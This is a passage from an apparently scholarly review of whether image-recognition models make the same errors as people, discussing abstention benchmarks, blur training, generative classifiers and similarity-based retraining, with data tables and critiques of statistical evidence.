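They also consider an elephant in a dark room that only one person in a hundred can make out, but that a model identifies with 95% confidence. An experimenter could turn up the lights to check whether the model is right. Lee and colleagues reply that this is impossible with a single still picture. They compare their test to the early phases of a drug trial, which establish that a drug is safe before anyone measures how well it works. A model would first have to show that it abstains when people do, and separate experiments could then test for superhuman vision.

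The argument about pure noise is sound, but it applies only once the picture has lost the information needed to identify the object. Models have beaten people on LAION-C, so human recognition can fail well before that point. The reply about the dark room is also weaker for a benchmark than for a model in use, because researchers make corrupted test pictures from clear photographs. They know what each picture shows and can check whether answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

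When everyone abstains, VisAlign's distance score doesn't distinguish a model that favours the correct label from one that favours a wrong label. Suppose all 134 people abstain on a darkened elephant. A model that gives "elephant" 0.95 and abstention 0.05 scores 0.88, and so does a model that gives the 0.95 to "zebra" instead. Under the reliability score, the first model gets 0 and the second loses c points.

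Another option is to set the limit where the model itself fails. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) gradually adds blur, noise and compression to a picture until the model being tested no longer recognises the object, then uses that version as an example of poor visual evidence. As models improve, it takes more distortion to reach this limit. But the limit can't show whether a model answers confidently when its users could not recognise the object, which someone supervising the model may need to know.

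The choice also depends on what happens after a model abstains. If a person takes over and looks at the same dark picture, abstaining gains little, because the person can't see the elephant either. Abstaining makes more sense if the person can move closer, switch on a light or slow the vehicle down. A driver-assistance camera that detects a pedestrian in darkness should still trigger a warning, even if the driver would have missed the pedestrian.

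The best reason for caution is that skill with one distortion often doesn't carry over to another, so a model whose confidence is justified in darkness may be just as confident, and wrong, in fog. It is therefore reasonable for a model to abstain by default when people can no longer recognise the object and nobody has tested the model in those conditions. If researchers have tested it there and found that its confidence matches its accuracy, there is little reason to make it abstain just because people would.

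## What makes a model's errors more like people's?

CLIP's errors match people's better than ResNet-50's do, but CLIP was also trained on about 300 times as many pictures, with captions and a different training method. Researchers can't tell from a ranking of finished models which of these differences matters. They have to change one and keep the rest fixed. They have done this for blur and, more recently, for generative training, but hardly at all for language.

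Most of the experiments use the human answers that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021, so their accuracy and error consistency (EC) scores are averages over the same 17 kinds of altered picture.

### More pictures, and captions

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, list scores for several networks in versions trained on different amounts of data:

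| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy (%) | EC with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.3 million | 58.3 | 0.192 |
| ResNet-101 (BiT) | 14 million | 67.2 | 0.252 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 70.6 | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |

The version trained on more data was more accurate in all three pairs, but EC rose clearly in only one, and differences of 0.02 could easily be noise. SWSL and BiT also changed the training method, so even these pairs don't isolate the effect of the number of pictures.

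Training with captions may do more to make a model's errors like people's. CLIP was about as accurate as the first ViT-L (70.8%) but had a higher EC, 0.281. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) also reports that vision-language models' errors are closer to people's than those of ImageNet-trained models. That analysis counts every answer except the shape as an error, so a model that follows shape, as people do, will tend to agree with them. In both comparisons, the models trained with captions were also trained on different pictures from the other models. A controlled test would train two copies of one network on the same pictures, one with captions and the other with category labels.

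Researchers can test the wording of the category names without retraining the model. With a single prompt, such as "A bad photo of a dog" for the dog category, CLIP reached 55.0% accuracy and an EC of 0.257. The higher scores above came from averaging over 80 prompts, which raised accuracy by 16 points but hardly changed how well the model's errors matched people's.

### Training on blurred pictures

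People see blur all the time, both away from the centre of their gaze and while their eyes refocus. Training photographs are mostly sharp, so a network can come to depend on fine detail. To test whether blurred pictures would change this, Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained three versions of each of eight CNN designs, varying only the blur in the training pictures. One version was trained only on sharp pictures. A "weak blur" version was trained on 69% sharp pictures and the rest mostly slightly blurred, in proportions based on eye-tracking during everyday tasks. A "strong blur" version was trained on five levels of blur in equal proportions, from none to a width of 8 pixels.

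Blur training raised both accuracy and EC on the 17 kinds of picture, although only one kind was blurred, and strong blur raised them most. On an extended version of ImageNet-C, accuracy rose significantly for 14 of 19 corruptions, including every kind of pixel noise, though strong blur did not help with low contrast or weather. This differs from the 2018 result, in which networks trained on one distortion did badly on others. A likely reason is that blur removes fine detail, which noise also spoils, so a network that has learned to use coarse features can cope with both. Consistent with this, the blur-trained CNNs responded most strongly to coarser patterns than ordinary CNNs did.

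Studies disagree somewhat about whether training on blurred pictures makes networks rely more on shape. After strong blur training, Jang and Tong's networks chose the shape over the texture more than 60% of the time. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures made networks respond to blur more like humans, but improved their recognition of overall shape only slightly or not at all. The amount of blur may explain the difference, since Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks also shifted only a little towards shape. The two studies also tested shape in different ways.

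Blur training raised EC from a low starting value. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that the blur-trained networks stay well below 0.2, while the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table above reaches 0.208. Jang and Tong trained all their networks on greyscale pictures with a fixed learning rate, which may have limited EC in every version. Their experiment shows that blur training helps, but the training recipe may matter as much.

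### Classifying with an image generator

Jaini and colleagues turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers. If all categories are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(category | picture) ∝ p(picture | category)

so the best answer is the category under which the picture is most probable. Imagen, one of the three, is a diffusion model, which means that it learned to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the researchers add noise to it and have the model remove the noise, once with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", once with "A bad photo of a cat", and so on. They repeat this at different noise levels t and choose the category y with the lowest average of

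w(t) × ‖x − x̂(y, t)‖²

Here x is the original picture, x̂ is the model's reconstruction, and w(t) gives more weight to light noise. This method is far too slow for practical use because each picture needs many reconstructions.

| Model | Picture width (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | EC with people | Shape share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 71 | 0.31 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 69 | 0.26 | 93 |
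| Parti | 256 | 58 | 0.23 | 92 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 224 | 55 | 0.26 | 80 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 | 71 | 0.28 | 57 |

Imagen had the highest EC of any model up to then but was no more accurate than CLIP. The other two generators did not beat CLIP with 80 prompts. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in size, training data, resolution and text encoding, so the table cannot show that generating pictures makes errors more human-like.

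They did run one experiment closer to a controlled comparison. Diffusion training adds noise to pictures, so they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same kind of noise. Its shape share rose from 21% to 57% and its EC from 0.21 to 0.24, while accuracy hardly changed (56% to 57%). When they added noise to the test pictures as well, the shape share rose to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43% and EC to 0.18. So a network can follow shape more often and still make errors less like people's. The noise-trained network also trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, so noise was not the only change.

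### Blurring the test pictures

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen receives its pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blur does. To see how much this loss of detail could explain, they altered the test pictures for a large CLIP model without changing its training. In one version they shrank each picture to 64 pixels and enlarged it again, and in another they applied a blur with a width of 2.5 pixels. The people had seen the pictures without this extra blur.

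| Observer | Accuracy (%) | EC with people | Shape share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78 | 0.28 | 60 |
| CLIP, shrunken pictures | 75 | 0.35 | 91 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 72 | 0.37 | 96 |
| Imagen | 71 | 0.31 | 99 |
| People | 72 | 0.43 | 96 |

This well-controlled result shows that a model doesn't need generative training to reach Imagen's EC. Blur also raised EC for almost all the other models tested, including ordinary ResNets. The result is weaker evidence about Imagen itself, because nobody ran Imagen on larger pictures. Stable Diffusion and Parti used larger pictures and did not beat CLIP's EC, which fits the explanation that Imagen's EC comes from the detail lost in shrinking. But both models also chose shape more than 90% of the time, so that loss of detail can't account for everything that generators have in common.

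Wolff and colleagues suggest that blur works because people also lose fine detail in a 200-millisecond glimpse. They chose the 2.5-pixel blur because it scored best on the test, which could have inflated its score. But a filter based on measurements of human contrast sensitivity published in 1979 scored almost the same, at 0.365. People would see more detail with more time, so a different filter might be needed.

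CLIP's accuracy fell as its error consistency (EC) rose, and part of the rise may come from that fall. EC cannot exceed about 0.84 when people are 72% accurate and CLIP is 78% accurate, but it can reach 1 when both are at 72%. Dividing CLIP's EC by these limits leaves a rise of only 0.33 to 0.37. The increase is larger under Klein and colleagues' copying model, where the share of human results that CLIP appears to copy rises from about 26% to 37%. The average accuracies aren't enough to show how much of the rise in EC comes from the fall in accuracy, because the benchmark calculates EC separately for each condition, and in some conditions the accuracies of people and CLIP may be much further apart.

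Beyond a certain point, the trade-off between accuracy and EC is unavoidable. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest EC that any set of answers could achieve at each level of accuracy. It peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The peak is higher than the EC between people because an ideal set of answers can follow the majority on each picture, while a real person also makes errors of their own. EC also rises as accuracy falls across the three versions of ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer, listed by Jaini and colleagues. Their accuracies are 84%, 80% and 64%, and their EC scores are 0.20, 0.26 and 0.28 respectively.

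### One weight between two training goals

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, set out to vary generative training while keeping the architecture and data fixed. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns only p(y | x), the probability of each category y given a picture x. They used a joint energy-based model, in which the same category scores f(x)[y] also say how probable the picture is:

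p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) ÷ Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y′]) ÷ Z

Both sums run over all categories y′. The softmax in the first line depends only on the differences between the scores, so their overall level can represent how typical the picture is. Z is a sum over every possible picture, which nobody can compute. Training avoids computing Z by raising the scores of real pictures and lowering those of pictures that the network generates from noise.

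The network then has two goals to maximise: L_D, the average log of p(y | x), and L_G, the average log of p(x). A single weight α mixes them:

L = α × r × L_G + (1 − α) × L_D

The factor r rescales the generative goal so that both goals have comparable influence on the network. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns only what pictures look like. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of one CNN on ImageNet, with α rising in steps of 0.1.

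EC was higher in the middle of the α range than at either end, and the paper puts the best α for the 17 kinds of picture at about 0.5 to 0.6. "Best" means closest to the human reference on each benchmark's measures, which probably combines accuracy with EC. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why the best α is also 0.5 to 0.6 for pictures with conflicting cues, where the shape share keeps rising with α. The paper shows accuracy only as a curve, without stating where it peaks, so it does not establish whether accuracy and EC peak at the same α.

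The low score at α = 1 is expected because that network was never trained on labels and its category scores started out random, so it could not have classified objects as people do. The hybrids in the middle of the range also did better than the network at α = 0, which is the informative comparison.

The title also suggests a sharper contrast with Imagen than the mathematics supports. The probability of a picture and its label together splits into the same two goals:

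log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

A generative classifier models this joint probability, which weights the two parts equally and so corresponds to α = 0.5, apart from the rescaling. The middle of the range may therefore be the closest match to how Jaini and colleagues used Imagen, which learned from captions as well as pictures. Even the best hybrids had a lower EC than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had far more training data.

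### What two training runs can establish

Each ImageNet network took days to train, and Chang Ortega and colleagues trained two per value of α, starting from different random seeds. Their graphs show the average with a band of one standard error on each side. With only two runs, that band stretches from one result to the other. A 95% confidence interval from the same two runs would be almost 13 times as wide.

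Using all 22 networks to estimate the noise makes the evidence stronger. If runs vary by about the same amount at every α, the average EC at two values of α must differ by a little over twice the standard deviation between runs for the two to be told apart. That may be enough to separate 0.5 from 0, but probably not 0.5 from 0.6. Picking the highest of 11 noisy averages also tends to pick one that is high partly by chance. New seeds don't show how EC would change with other pictures or people.

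The paper's broader argument is that the best α was between the lowest and highest values tried on all six of its tests, which also cover things like judging how glossy a surface looks. But nine of the 11 values are in that range, so if α made no difference and the six tests were independent, all six best values would still fall there about 30% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for four of the six being near 0.5 or 0.6. However, three of those four tests used the same ImageNet networks, so one lucky run could have improved the results on several of them. More runs at 0, 0.3 and 0.5 would test the claim better than more values of α.

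The two 2026 papers also report different values for the target, the EC between people. Wolff and colleagues give 0.43, and Chang Ortega and colleagues give 0.39 for what should be the same human data. They may have averaged it differently. Blurred CLIP, at 0.37, is close to human agreement if 0.39 is right, but still some way short of it if the figure is 0.43.

### Training on human similarity judgements

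Researchers can also train a model on people's similarity judgments. In the odd-one-out study described earlier, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the training goal and training data affected how well models agreed with people, while architecture and size had little effect. Some of the evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which ResNet-50s trained with different goals differed substantially, while different architectures trained with the same goal scored about the same.

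They then adjusted the networks' representations to fit people's choices. If x is a network's list of numbers for a picture, they replaced it with Wx, where W is a table of weights, and measured the similarity of pictures i and j as

S(i, j) = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j)

They chose W to make people's odd-one-out choices as probable as possible. Agreement with people rose substantially on objects left out of the fitting and on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

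None of this has to change how a network labels a picture. Suppose the last layer computes category scores as Vx. If W is invertible, a new last layer VW⁻¹ applied to Wx gives exactly the same scores. The network would agree better with people about similarity but label every picture as before, so its accuracy and EC would not change.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025) retrained the networks themselves. The researchers first fitted a "teacher" model to the human choices, including how uncertain people were. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet pictures into broad groups, then drew sets of three, with two pictures from one group and one from another. They then trained "student" networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities for these sets, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights. Using the teacher let them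 generate as many examples as they wanted from a limited number of human answers.

Before the extra training, an ordinary ViT agreed with people's majority choice on 36% of new odd-one-out questions about very different kinds of things, which is close to guessing. After the training, every student network reached at least 65%. The original ViT placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. After the training, it placed them close to other animals.

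The students were also more accurate on tests with new subtypes of familiar categories and on ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that fool a ResNet-50, where they gained up to 9.5 percentage points. The researchers measured this by training a new last layer on each network's representation. Their main results do not include EC, so they show that similarity training can make a network more accurate on difficult photographs, but not that it fails on the same ones as people.

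### Do matching similarities bring matching errors?

The evidence is indirect and conflicting. Models trained on pictures and text tend to do well on both measures, but they also differ from ImageNet networks in many other ways. For image generators, the two measures give different results. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ImageNet classifiers did. But in the comparison by Jaini and colleagues, Stable Diffusion had an EC of 0.26, against 0.21 for ResNet-50.

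Similarity judgements are likely to contain little information about which pictures people get wrong, because people made them on clear photographs of objects they could recognise. The judgements show that people see a zebra as more like a horse than like a teapot, but not how much blur it takes before they can no longer name the zebra.

They may have more effect on which wrong answer a model gives. After retraining, a network that groups animals together might mistake a blurred bear for a dog, as a person might, rather than for a chair. EC would not change, but misclassification agreement (MA) could rise. The retrained networks are public, so researchers could compare each network's EC and MA before and after similarity training on the 17 kinds of altered picture.
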